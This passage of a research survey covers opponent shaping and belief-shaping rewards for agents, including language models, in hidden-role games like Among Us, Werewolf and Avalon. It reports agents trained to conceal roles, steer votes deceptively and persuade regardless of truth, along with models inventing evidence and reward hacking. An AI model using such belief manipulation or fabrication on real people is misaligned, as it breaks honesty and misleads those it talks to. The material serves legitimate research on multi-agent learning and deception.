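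Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 a round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The LOLA agents' behaviour matched this strategy 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for ordinary learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which scored −1.54. Two LOLA agents playing each other did better, scoring −1.04 each.

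OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) presented LOLA as a small step towards agents that model other minds. A LOLA agent represents the other player's policy and how that player learns, but not necessarily what that player believes about the world.

LOLA as first described also needs direct access to the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested it with and without this access in the coin game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its moves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which tries shaping with language models, adds that LOLA assumes a known learning rule,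 relies on noisy higher-order derivatives and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

Later methods need less information. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) learns over many games how to influence an opponent's learning, without explicitly modelling the opponent. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA rediscovered tit-for-tat, while M-FOS found a strategy that game theorists had identified only recently. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has observed. The rule came first of nine in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ahead of a version of LOLA that infers the opponent's policy. That version of LOLA did worse in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, coming sixth of seven.

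Lee and colleagues also checked whether their rule shaped its opponent. By the end of 50 matches, an ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent exploiting it cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed over time. However, the rule contains no explicit model of how the opponent learns or what it believes.

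### Shaping a belief instead

In D-BOS, the agent shapes the observer's belief about the agent's role. This belief changes within a single game, and if there are two possible roles, it is one number. The method has four steps.

The calculation begins with the agent's policy network, which takes a role as one of its inputs. The same network can therefore give the probability of an action for an imposter and for an innocent player. Sane and colleagues take the logs of these probabilities, ℓ, and add the logs of the observer's current beliefs. They then apply softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

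b_(t+1) = softmax(ℓ_t + log b_t)

This is Bayes' rule in another form. In the example, log 0.6 + log 0.2 = log 0.12 and log 0.3 + log 0.8 = log 0.24, so softmax again gives a suspicion of 0.12/0.36, or one third. The form is useful because its derivative is simple. If the new suspicion is b, a small change in the log of the imposter's probability of taking the action changes b by b(1 − b) times that amount. At one third, this factor is 0.22, so an imposter that takes the action with probability 0.54 instead of 0.6 lowers the suspicion by about 0.023. At a suspicion of 0.98, the factor is only 0.02, so a small change in behaviour has almost no effect.

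Next, the training program applies k of these updates in sequence, using actions the agent took during play. Suppose the agent took the revealing action and then the reassuring one. The imposter explanation has weight 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.012 and the innocent one 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096, so suspicion ends at 0.012/0.108, or about 0.11. The program can then calculate how changing the probability of either action would have altered this final belief.

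A second network, the belief critic, estimates what the final belief is worth. It learns to predict the agent's future reward in the game from the agent's observation and the estimated beliefs of all the observers. If agents have tended to win when suspicion was low, the critic predicts more reward for lower suspicion. The program follows the derivative of this prediction back through the k updates and into the policy, making revealing actions less likely. If agents have tended to win when others recognised them, the same calculation makes revealing actions more likely. With several observers, the predicted reward can rise with one observer's belief and fall with another's. Nothing in the objective except the task reward favours revealing or concealing the role, so the task reward determines which the agent does.

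Finally, Sane and colleagues add the resulting gradient, g_BOS, to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy through small, limited steps. They calculate g_BOS once for each batch of games, keeping the critic fixed, and spread it over PPO's M steps:

θ ← θ − α(∇L_PPO + g_BOS/M)

They can also use a more stable version of the correction, which limits its size and ignores stretches of play when the observer is already nearly certain. One network supplies the policies for every role, so the correction could in principle lower suspicion by making innocent players behave more like imposters. The researchers guard against this by applying the correction only to the shaping agent's role.

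Sane and colleagues are only partly right to call BBM myopic for calculating a separate reward at every step, because reinforcement learning maximises the sum of those rewards. In the two-action example the rewards are −0.51 and +1.10, and their sum, 0.59, is the log of 0.2/0.11. Apart from discounting, an agent trained on this total has a reason to accept some suspicion now if it can reduce suspicion by more later. A more important difference is that D-BOS can learn that a fall in suspicion from 0.8 to 0.4 matters more than one from 0.02 to 0.01.

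The critic's estimates have their own weaknesses. The critic learns from correlations, so it may overvalue low suspicion if suspicion is low in games that the imposter is winning for some other reason. It also judges the new belief together with what the agent actually observed k steps later, so it ignores how the observers' changed beliefs would have changed their actions during those k steps.

D-BOS has the same mathematical form as LOLA. In both, the agent's behaviour changes an internal state of the opponent, and the gradient includes the effect of that change on the agent's reward. In LOLA, this state is the opponent's parameters. The learning step that updates them is already a derivative, so differentiating it produces second derivatives. D-BOS uses the opponent's belief instead and differentiates its softmax update, which requires only first derivatives.

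Sane and colleagues equate shaping an observer's belief with shaping its policy. To do so, they assume that the observer mixes its responses to each possible role in proportion to its beliefs, and that these responses do not depend on the agent's parameters. The second assumption holds at best approximately in the experiments, because all the players share one network.

### Errors in the second-order estimate

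An agent cannot see the observer's belief, so it starts from an estimate and updates it using further estimates. Let ε be the largest error, over the possible roles, in the log-probability of an action when the agent misjudges what the observer thinks it can see. Sane and colleagues prove that after k updates, the errors in the estimated belief, summed over all roles, are at most 2kε. With ε at 0.1 and k at 3, the sum is at most 0.6, so if there are two roles, the estimated suspicion is off by at most 0.3. The bound is loose, as the worst possible error in this case is about 0.15.

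They also bound the error in the shaping gradient. The bound grows with k² and 1/b_min², where b_min is the smallest probability given to any role in either the observer's beliefs or the agent's estimate. If b_min is 0.05, the second factor is 400. A longer chain can connect an action with later consequences, but it also lets more error accumulate. The gradient should be most reliable while the observer is still undecided.

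Both bounds assume that the agent's estimate is correct when the chain begins, but during training each chain starts from a running estimate that may already be wrong because of earlier moves. The bounds also give only a maximum, so they don't show that a longer chain will do worse in practice.

### Results in three games

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with BBM and with PPO trained on the game's reward alone. In Rescue the General, the shaping agent was the red player. Their version of Avalon has two spies and three resistance members. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on the proposal, and any spy on the team can sabotage the mission. The players cannot talk.

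The coin game differs from the one used for LOLA. One red agent plays against three blue observers on a 5 × 5 grid for 30 steps. The red agent has a random role in each game, either selfish or altruistic. An altruistic red agent loses a point when it takes a blue coin.

The table gives the shaping side's average result and standard error for each method. Higher averages are better in every column. In the canonical mode, the agent's own observation is used in place of what the observer thinks the agent can see. In the estimated mode, a trained module estimates what the observer thinks the agent can see.

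| Method | Rescue the General, win rate | Avalon, win rate | Coin game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.960 ± 0.147 |
| BBM | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | −5.307 ± 0.285 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, canonical | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.000 ± 0.251 |
| D-BOS, k = 3, canonical | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.013 ± 0.195 |
| D-BOS, k = 5, canonical | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.227 ± 0.848 |
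| D-BOS, k = 1, estimated | – | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – |
| D-BOS, k = 3, estimated | – | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |

The estimated mode in Avalon gives the only convincing improvement over PPO. Each method had three training runs. With k = 1, the estimated mode won 49%, 53% and 65% of games, compared with 34%, 29% and 40% for PPO. Its worst run beat PPO's best, and the same is true with k = 3. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other about one time in twenty by chance. The result is encouraging, but there were only three runs per method, and the researchers tried several settings of D-BOS.

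In Rescue the General, the best D-BOS setting had twice PPO's win rate, but the difference is only about 0.7 standard errors. All the methods got worse during training as the blue team learned to win. D-BOS with k = 1 was the last to decline, at about 120 million of the 150 million steps. The win rates were measured at the end of training, so they partly reflect how far each method had declined by then.

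In the coin game, D-BOS did slightly worse than PPO when k was 1 or 3. It did better when k was 5, but by less than one standard error. Sane and colleagues attribute the weak results to roles that change every game and movements that reveal little about the roles.

They also claim, on slight evidence, that the results show the value of looking several steps ahead and that the drop at k = 5 in Rescue the General confirms their error bound. In Avalon's estimated mode, k = 1 did better than k = 3. In the canonical mode, k = 5 did about as well as k = 3 in Avalon and did best in the coin game. The improvement in Avalon seems to have come more from the estimated observations than from longer chains.

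BBM had the lowest average in all three games, even though Aitchison and colleagues had found that it helped in Rescue the General. Sane and colleagues suggest that BBM agents act so cautiously that observers notice, but they do not test this explanation. In Rescue the General, BBM trailed PPO by only about 1.2 standard errors. In Avalon, BBM did better than PPO in one of the three runs, with a win rate of 44% against 34%, but its win rates in the other two were only 15% and 14%. BBM was unreliable in this implementation, but the results are too noisy to establish that it generally makes agents worse.

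The comparison also leaves out other opponent-shaping methods. Sane and colleagues say that LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment would need too much computation in these games. This is plausible for LOLA, which uses second derivatives, but less so for Advantage Alignment, which steers an opponent using estimates of how good each action is for both players. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), Advantage Alignment can be added to PPO and works with more than two agents, partial observation and complex inputs. It may still be hard to use, since Lee and colleagues excluded it from their tournament after failing to reproduce its published results.

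The experiments also do not clearly show that D-BOS can choose between revealing and concealing a role. The red player in Rescue the General has no teammates to inform. In Avalon, the spies know each other in the standard version but not in a "blind" version, and win rates for the two are not reported separately. An altruistic agent in the coin game might benefit from being recognised, but the results for that game were inconclusive.

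### Assumptions about the observers

D-BOS assumes that observers know how the agent would behave in each role, because it takes the likelihoods from the agent's current policy network. A real observer has to learn this from experience. If imposters start taking the reassuring action as often as innocent players do, the action immediately stops affecting the calculated belief. An observer trained on earlier games may keep finding it reassuring for some time, and a person might have had different expectations from the start.

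The canonical mode also assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent sees. This is reasonable when everyone has nearly the same view. In Avalon, however, a spy's observation includes the fact that it is a spy. To work out how a resistance member would have acted, the calculation gives this observation to the resistance policy, although no resistance member ever receives such an observation in play.

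The estimated mode only partly deals with this. It needs an estimate of what the observer thinks the agent can see, but Sane and colleagues train the module to predict what the observer itself sees. A resistance observer's view does not include the spy's secret, so it may be a better basis for judging innocent behaviour. But the calculation then gives the spy policy an observation that no spy would have. The better win rates show that these predictions were useful, but not that they were accurate second-order beliefs.

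The evaluation does not test this directly either, because it reports wins and returns but not how far the observers' beliefs moved. Each method also faced different opponents, the ones trained alongside its agent, so a higher win rate may partly reflect weaker opponents. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the shaping would work on opponents the agent had not trained with.

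They also say that observers need not literally follow Bayes' rule, as long as the rule is a useful approximation. It could be a poor approximation for observers who suspect manipulation. Rosenschein, Dayan and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited depth of reasoning about others can be manipulated by one that reasons more deeply. Their remedy, which first appeared in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), adds a detector for unusual behaviour to the agent's Bayesian inference. The agent can then detect that another player is deceiving it, even without understanding how, and deter that player with a credible threat. In tests on one game of pure conflict and one with partly shared interests, more sophisticated opponents exploited such agents less. If the observer were such an agent, the softmax update could predict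 that its suspicion was falling when it was preparing to retaliate.

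## Language models in Among Us, rewarded for changing other players' suspicions

The agents in Rescue the General and in Sane and colleagues' version of Avalon could mislead each other only through their moves. Sarkar and colleagues had language models play Among Us and let them talk before every vote. They rewarded each speaker for how its message changed the other players' suspicions, and used no examples of people playing the game.

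### The game and the poll

Their version of Among Us has four crewmates and one imposter on a small grid of rooms. The standard layout is a two-by-two grid with four tasks per crewmate. Players see who else is in the room and who is walking in or out. A crewmate working on a task sees nothing until the task is finished, so the imposter can kill someone else in the room without that crewmate noticing. The imposter has no tasks, but other players can't distinguish standing still from doing a task.

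When a player reports a body, the survivors gather in a central room. Each speaks twice, in a random order, using at most 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per message. They then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. If the vote is tied or abstention wins, nobody leaves. The crewmates win by voting out the imposter or finishing all their tasks. The imposter wins when only one crewmate remains.

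The living crewmates are polled on how they intend to vote before the discussion and between messages, and the poll has no effect on the game. On their poster, Sarkar and colleagues call a crewmate's probability of voting for the true imposter a proxy for belief. This caution is reasonable because a player might vote with the majority against someone it thinks is innocent.

### Listening and speaking

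The poll supplies two training signals. The first is the listening loss:

L_listen = −log π(q | τ)

Here τ is everything the crewmate has seen, done and heard, q is a vote for the true imposter, and π(q | τ) is the probability that the crewmate gives to that vote. The loss is 1.39 at a probability of 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9. The imposter's identity is available during training, so this is ordinary supervised learning, and it trains only first-order beliefs. The loss also applies before anyone has spoken, which trains crewmates to draw conclusions from what they saw, so a crewmate that witnessed the murder should start the discussion nearly certain who the imposter is.

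There is no right answer for what to say, so Sarkar and colleagues train speaking by reinforcement:

r = B_t − B_t′

B_t = Σ_k π_k(q | τ_k)

B_t is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true imposter after the message, and B_t′ is the same sum at the previous poll. Suppose three crewmates survive. Before the message, the two listeners each give the imposter a probability of 0.25, and the speaker gives 0.40. After it, the listeners give 0.50 and 0.45, while the speaker stays at 0.40. The sum rises from 0.90 to 1.35, so the speaker earns the difference, 0.45.

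The sum is also the expected number of crewmate votes against the imposter if the vote came immediately. If the three crewmates in the example vote independently, the chance that at least two of them choose the imposter rises from 0.21 to 0.43.

The reward uses plain probabilities, whereas BBM uses logarithms, so doubling a listener's suspicion from 0.4 to 0.8 earns far more than doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02. Sarkar and colleagues describe the reward as depending on the other crewmates' beliefs, but the sum in the formula includes the speaker, so a crewmate could earn some reward when its own message makes it more certain.

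Imposters train on the negative of the speaking reward, so the message in the example would give an imposter −0.45. For crewmates, the full method combines the listening loss and the speaking reward with the game's reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus some reward for completing tasks. The speaking reward has a weight of 1, so a crewmate's reward for this message is nearly half the reward for winning.

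### What each signal added

Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, a recurrent language model, because one player's history can run to tens of thousands of tokens and RWKV uses the same amount of computation for each new token. They chose the version with 1.5 billion parameters after finding that larger ones were little better. With the listening loss alone, this model's accuracy at identifying the imposter rose from 0.20 to 0.62, compared with a rise from 0.22 to 0.65 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Even the smallest model, with 169 million parameters, reached 0.60. In this training data, untrained models wrote the discussions and the moves were random, so most of the useful evidence was probably what the crewmates had seen.

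The researchers then tested which parts of the method mattered, training each version three times. The imposter and one of the crewmates in these tests had been through listening training only. The results were as follows:

- Untrained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both won less than 20% of games.
- Crewmates trained on the game's reward alone won clearly more often than the larger untrained model, but they could not identify the imposter. Even when they started from a model that had learned to do so, they soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability.
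- Adding the listening loss to the game's reward produced another large improvement.
- Adding the speaking reward as well produced the best crewmates, which won about twice as often as those trained on the game's reward alone.

The last step, rewarding crewmates for changing each other's beliefs, contributed little, so most of the doubling came from training them to form accurate first-order beliefs. Sarkar and colleagues explain that crewmates trained only to listen already produced coherent messages and often shared their suspicions, so better listening indirectly improved the discussion.

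Even the small gain may not be due to the speaking reward. The researchers gave the listening loss a weight of 3.0 in the full method but 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward, because this weight strongly affected the stability of training. The heavier listening loss could therefore account for some or all of the improvement.

The methods generally ranked in the same order in other layouts and with different numbers of tasks and players. All of them did worse with more tasks, because it is then harder to win without finding the imposter, and better with more crewmates, because the crew can still win after a mistaken vote.

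### Imposters that learn to mislead

The imposter in those tests had never trained to deceive anyone, so the crewmates might have learned habits that a cleverer opponent could exploit. Sarkar and colleagues checked this with iterated self-play, in which each side trains against earlier versions of the other. After a few iterations, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run. This roughly even split is meaningful because the game is asymmetrical, and untrained crewmates lost more than 80% of games even to an imposter that was not trying to mislead them.

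The trained imposters answered accusations by accusing someone else, in the same style as the crewmates. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, so they sometimes helped the imposter. Untrained imposters did this too, though less, probably because language models tend to imitate the text that comes before their turn.

These results show that the crewmates can withstand imposters trained in the same process and built on the same kind of language model. A person or a different model might find weaknesses that these imposters did not.

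### Silence, gibberish and stray commands

Several earlier versions of the training failed. In one, the researchers set too low a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The discussions turned from English into random tokens within a few iterations, and the models stopped improving. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a later self-play method for Werewolf, prepares its model with supervised training on conversations between expert human players. The paper still describes reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, as a central challenge.

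Crewmates that all learned together sometimes adopted a convention of silence. Each sent an empty message on its turn, and they all voted out the one player who spoke, the imposter. Another convention was to wait in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or vote out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game in the first iteration but would fail against an imposter that knew about them.

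Belief-based rewards do not prevent this failure. Once all the crewmates stay silent, speaking is strong evidence of guilt, so a listener is right to suspect anyone who speaks. To prevent it, Sarkar and colleagues fixed one crewmate's policy after listening training and let only the others continue to learn. The fixed crewmate kept talking, so voting out anyone who spoke would now eject an innocent player.

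In the remaining failure, game commands appeared in the conversation. Each move is a single token, so training that made useful moves more likely also made those tokens more likely in speech. The researchers added a loss for predicting the next observation from the game, which preserved the model's ability to write ordinary text. As a side effect, the crewmates' messages came to resemble those observations. A crewmate might say that Green is leaving the room where the body is, which makes Green look guilty.

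### Invented evidence

Sarkar and colleagues report that crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever would persuade the others to vote out the imposter. In one sample game, a player finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then says the body was in room (1,0) and claims that Red killed Blue, although Blue is alive and speaks next. Red is in fact the imposter, and the others vote Red out.

The speaking reward is the same for a false report as for a true one that has the same effect on other players' suspicions. The listening loss does not discourage believing false reports either, as long as invented accusations usually point to the right player. Abdulhai and colleagues' training penalises a speaker for leaving its listener with false beliefs, so it could in principle discourage false details even when the conclusion is correct.

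The crewmates may not be lying strategically. Green's claim looks more like confusion, since a player trying to be convincing would not announce the death of someone who is present. Sarkar and colleagues say the crewmates' unsupported claims may simply reflect small models' poor recall of what happened, but they still consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and call for future work on truthfulness.

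### Similar rewards in other settings

Two later papers develop closely related rewards, though neither repeats the Among Us experiment or cites it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, reward a message for its effect on what the next player is likely to say. Their agents play Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf. A large commercial model drafts each message and lists three replies it would like from the next player and three it would not. A model with 7 billion parameters then rewrites the draft, and training rewards the rewrite as follows:

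r = Σ log P(wanted reply) − Σ log P(unwanted reply)

The probabilities come from another language model, which stands in for the listener because the researchers cannot read probabilities from the commercial models that play the game. During training, the researchers give this model the next player's hidden role. Adding the rewriter to the strongest existing agent raised its overall win rate from 38.6% to 44.7% in Werewolf, from 57.4% to 61.3% in Avalon and from 48.5% to 51.5% in One Night Ultimate Werewolf.

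When the reward covered only the unwanted replies, the rewriter had essentially no benefit. A message can make three particular replies unlikely in many ways that don't help the speaker, such as changing the subject. In a test with 16 volunteers, who each played five games of Werewolf, people voted against the strongest agent an average of 0.39 times per game with the rewriter and 0.54 times without it. The messages became longer during training.

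*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with almost the same form as B_t − B_t′. The speaker tries to persuade a simulated person to accept a proposal. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants a senior doctor to replace a protocol he helped to pioneer. After each reply, the training program asks the simulated person three yes-or-no questions in a temporary copy of the conversation, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The belief score is the average of P(yes) − P(no) across the three questions, and the speaker's reward is half of any increase in that score.

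The table shows how often speakers won full acceptance in 120 test scenarios.

| Reward in training | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 35.8% |
| Belief change only | 19.2% |
| Outcome and belief change | 52.5% |
| Outcome and belief change, with twice the weight on belief change | 30.0% |

With the weight on belief change doubled, the speaker learned to make the simulated people about as favourable to the proposal as with the best setting, but they committed to it much less often. Without any belief reward, repeated attempts at a scenario often ended the same way, so the training method had nothing to learn from them.

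This may explain why the belief reward helped more here than in Among Us, where the listening loss already gave crewmates frequent feedback from the same polls. Liu and colleagues' listener does not learn, so their training has no such loss. However, they trained only one model for each weight and compared the best checkpoints, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Liu and colleagues trained their speaker against one language model, Qwen3-14B, but it also persuaded two others, winning full acceptance in 75% of 60 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. They did not test it on people. They also reward the speaker for moving the listener towards whatever it proposes, whereas the crewmates' reward in Among Us at least favours the truth about who the imposter is.

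*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) instead rewards an agent for increases in the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which encourages it to seek information. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues reward an agent separately for reading other players and for influencing them.

### Whether the speakers model their listeners

Sarkar and colleagues' reward uses the listeners' actual voting probabilities, so it avoids the errors in second-order estimates that affect D-BOS. But the speaker never has to make such an estimate and can do well just by learning which kinds of message usually work.

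Naming a player seems to raise suspicion of that player, even when the remark is favourable. Sarkar and colleagues draw this conclusion on their project page from a game in which one crewmate says that neither Player 4 nor Player 0 is the imposter, but still votes against Player 4, whom the group ejects. The example is not conclusive, because another player had already accused Player 4, and naming Player 0 in the same remark had no such result.

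Another sample from the same page shows more clearly how little a message's content can matter. The imposter's first message includes a warning to wait at least six seconds before killing again, a restriction that applies only to imposters. But two crewmates have named an innocent player, who receives three of the four votes. If listeners respond to names and ignore a near-confession, a speaker gains little by working out what each of them knows.

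*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures listeners' responses to accusations more systematically. It takes 1,224 accusations from 200 games of Werewolf and asks 40 configurations of openly available models how each accusation changes their beliefs about the accuser and the accused. This could show how far the effect of naming a player depends on who is speaking, but it would describe the listeners' beliefs, not the speaker's model of them.

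In Among Us, changing which crewmates saw the murder would be equivalent to putting Sally at the window. If a speaker saw the murder with one crewmate while another was elsewhere, it should direct its evidence at the absent player, since the other witness needs no persuading. If the researchers changed which crewmate was present, the message should change too. Sarkar and colleagues did not run such a test.

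Liu and colleagues' speaker begins about 80% of conversations by asking about the listener's concerns. They attribute this pattern to reinforcement learning without explicit instructions about the order of the conversation. But the prompt tells every speaker to diagnose first and to ask about concerns before arguing, so training may have made the speaker better at following that advice. Asking a question also does not show that the speaker uses the answer to form a belief about what the listener thinks. Direct tests of beliefs during play, such as AmongUs-X, address this more closely than rewards for persuasion can.

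## Separate rewards for reading and influencing players in hidden-role games

In Among Us, training crewmates to identify the imposter improved their play much more than rewarding them for persuasive messages. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues call these two skills social reading and social influence. In a preprint from October 2026, they used reinforcement learning to fine-tune open language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models on wins and losses alone, then rewarded each skill separately, and finally rewarded both together.

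Most of the experiments use Werewolf and Avalon. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who kill someone each night. By day, the survivors discuss what happened and vote one player out. One Night Werewolf has a single night and a single vote. This version of Avalon has discussion as well as votes and missions. One good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are but has to hide that knowledge. If the good side succeeds in its missions, an evil player called the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin.

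### Training on wins and losses

In the first experiments, the model being trained controlled one player, whose role varied from game to game. Language models that did not learn controlled the other players. The model being trained received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, so its average reward was its win rate.

In Avalon the win rate rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but it averaged only 0.25 over the whole run, so it must have stayed near its starting level for most of training. In Werewolf it peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In One Night Werewolf it ended about where it began. Zhang and colleagues see the clearest progress in Secret Hitler, another game of hidden teams, but the final win rate there, about 0.63, was only slightly above the run's average of 0.61.

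The peak in Werewolf may be luck. Several of the values reported for these games (0.88, 0.75, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.38) are multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimals, as they would be if each point came from eight games. In that case, a player with an even chance of winning each game would reach 0.88 or more about once every 28 training steps.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to judge a single message by wins and losses. Suppose that naming the right suspect early raises a side's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.52. It would take about 5,000 games with the message and 5,000 without it to distinguish that difference from chance. If the same message raises the chance that a particular listener votes for the suspect from 0.3 to 0.5, about 50 games of each kind would be enough.

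The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives everything the model writes in a game the same score, whether or not each message was good. The model plays a group of games from comparable starting points, and each game's score is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If the model wins three games out of eight, each win scores +1.29 and each loss −0.77. Training therefore makes a false accusation more likely if the model won the game and a correct one less likely if it lost. If the model wins all eight games or loses all eight, every score is zero and it learns nothing from them.

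Outcome reward worked better when the result depended heavily on one decision. The researchers also trained models in fixed Avalon roles, still rewarding only wins, and of the four roles, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The Assassin can win just by identifying Merlin, while the other roles depend on a mixture of voting, persuasion and concealment. The trained Assassin often replied with brief agreement during the missions and focused on the final choice.

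*One Model, All Roles* reports a better result from outcome reward in Werewolf, where the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% with the trained model. One model played every role and received 1 for winning and 0 for losing, with a 25% reduction for players eliminated early. Training also included a supervised start on expert games and checks by GPT-5 that each message was natural, showed some reasoning and followed the required format. A message that failed received zero reward for that turn, even if the player won the game. The researchers also stopped training when too many messages failed, and they report that training broke down easily without these measures. GPT-5 checked the quality of the text but did not measure anyone's beliefs.

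### Reading who is evil

For social reading, the model sees part of a game and states which players it thinks are evil, or which are werewolves. The program knows the true roles and scores the answer:

R_read = average of m_read(b, z)

Here b is the belief the model states, z is the truth, and m_read is the score for one answer. For a single category, such as one player's role, the score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. For a set of suspects, it is the F1 score, which combines the share of named suspects who are werewolves with the share of werewolves who were named. If there are two werewolves and the model names two suspects, one correctly, the answer scores 0.5.

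Unlike the listening loss in Among Us, which used the probability that a crewmate gave to the right answer, this reward does not depend on the model's confidence in its answer. It therefore trains accuracy but does not directly train calibration.

Accuracy rose during training for every model with a completed run:

| Model | Hidden teams in Avalon | Werewolves in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
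| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | unfinished | 0.29 to 0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek-7B's curve in Avalon a placeholder until a stable run finishes. In early runs, their reward had traded off accuracy on good players against detection of evil ones, so they were replacing it with a reward for plain accuracy. But a model can reach 60% accuracy in a five-player game with two evil players by calling everyone good. Qwen2.5-7B's 0.78 is a solid improvement on that baseline, but a final accuracy of 0.70 is less impressive. The preprint also lists Llama-3.1-8B among its models but gives no results for it.

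The improvement in Werewolf seems reproducible. In four runs with different random seeds, the reward rose by 20.2, 17.4, 35.7 and 14.8 percentage points between the first and last 20 updates. These gains vary enough that much of the difference between models in the table may be due to chance.

The largest gains came late in games. In one run of Qwen2.5-7B on Avalon, training raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.71 at the first mission, from 0.48 to 0.85 at the second and from 0.41 to 0.80 at the third. In Werewolf, it raised the F1 score from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. Before training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated, perhaps because it lost track of the longer transcript, but after training it did better with more evidence. The preprint presents this run as representative but does not report the same breakdown for other runs.

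Some of the late improvement in Avalon may come more from logic than from understanding other players. A sabotaged mission proves that at least one of its members is evil, and players have more of these results to combine in later stages. A model could use them well without learning anything about how evil players talk.

### Steering votes and approvals

The influence reward compares what a speaker was trying to achieve with what the other players then did:

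R_inf = average of m_inf(u, A, z)

Here u is the speaker's intended target, A is the other players' later actions, and z is again the true roles. The score m_inf depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues describe it in words for each of their two influence tasks but do not give the weights of its parts.

The vote-steering task uses One Night Werewolf. The trained model plays the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's side wins. During the discussion, it picks a target who is not the Werewolf. Its reward is higher when more of the other players cast their final votes for that target, and lower when they vote for the Werewolf.

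In the team-approval task, the model sees a position in Avalon and a proposed mission team, and writes one message. The other players vote on the team before seeing the message and again after reading it. The reward depends mainly on whether the second vote has the intended result, with an additional amount for any shift in the others' votes. Suppose the aim is approval, and one of four other players approves before the message and three approve after it. The team passes, which earns the main reward, and the share of the others voting as intended rises from 0.25 to 0.75, which earns the additional amount.

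The table shows the gains between the first and last 20 training steps, apparently in percentage points. The first three columns of figures come from vote steering and the last from team approval.

| Model | Votes for the chosen target | Votes kept off the Werewolf | Werewolf side's win rate | Approval votes with the intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
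| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

The first column could overstate the Minion's influence, because the Minion picks its own target and can raise its score by predicting whom the group will vote for and choosing that player. The number of votes kept off the Werewolf is better evidence, since predicting the vote does not by itself protect the Werewolf. By that measure, DeepSeek-7B learned to steer votes and Qwen2.5-7B probably did, while the other models' gains of about 3 points are hard to distinguish from noise. In four further runs of Qwen2.5-7B, the gain in votes for the target ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points.

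Team approval gives a cleaner measurement because the first vote shows what the players would have done without the message. All five models improved, and the other players' votes moved further towards the intended result. The design resembles Sarkar and colleagues' polls before and after each message in Among Us, except that they recorded probabilities instead of votes. Neither task requires the message to be true, and the Minion's task rewards misleading others.

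Longer messages do not explain all of these gains. Qwen2.5-7B wrote much longer messages as it learned to steer votes, but DeepSeek-7B wrote shorter ones as it got better at team approval. The experiments do not show why the messages worked. A listener might respond to the evidence in a message, its confident tone or just the name it mentions.

### What the agents have to know

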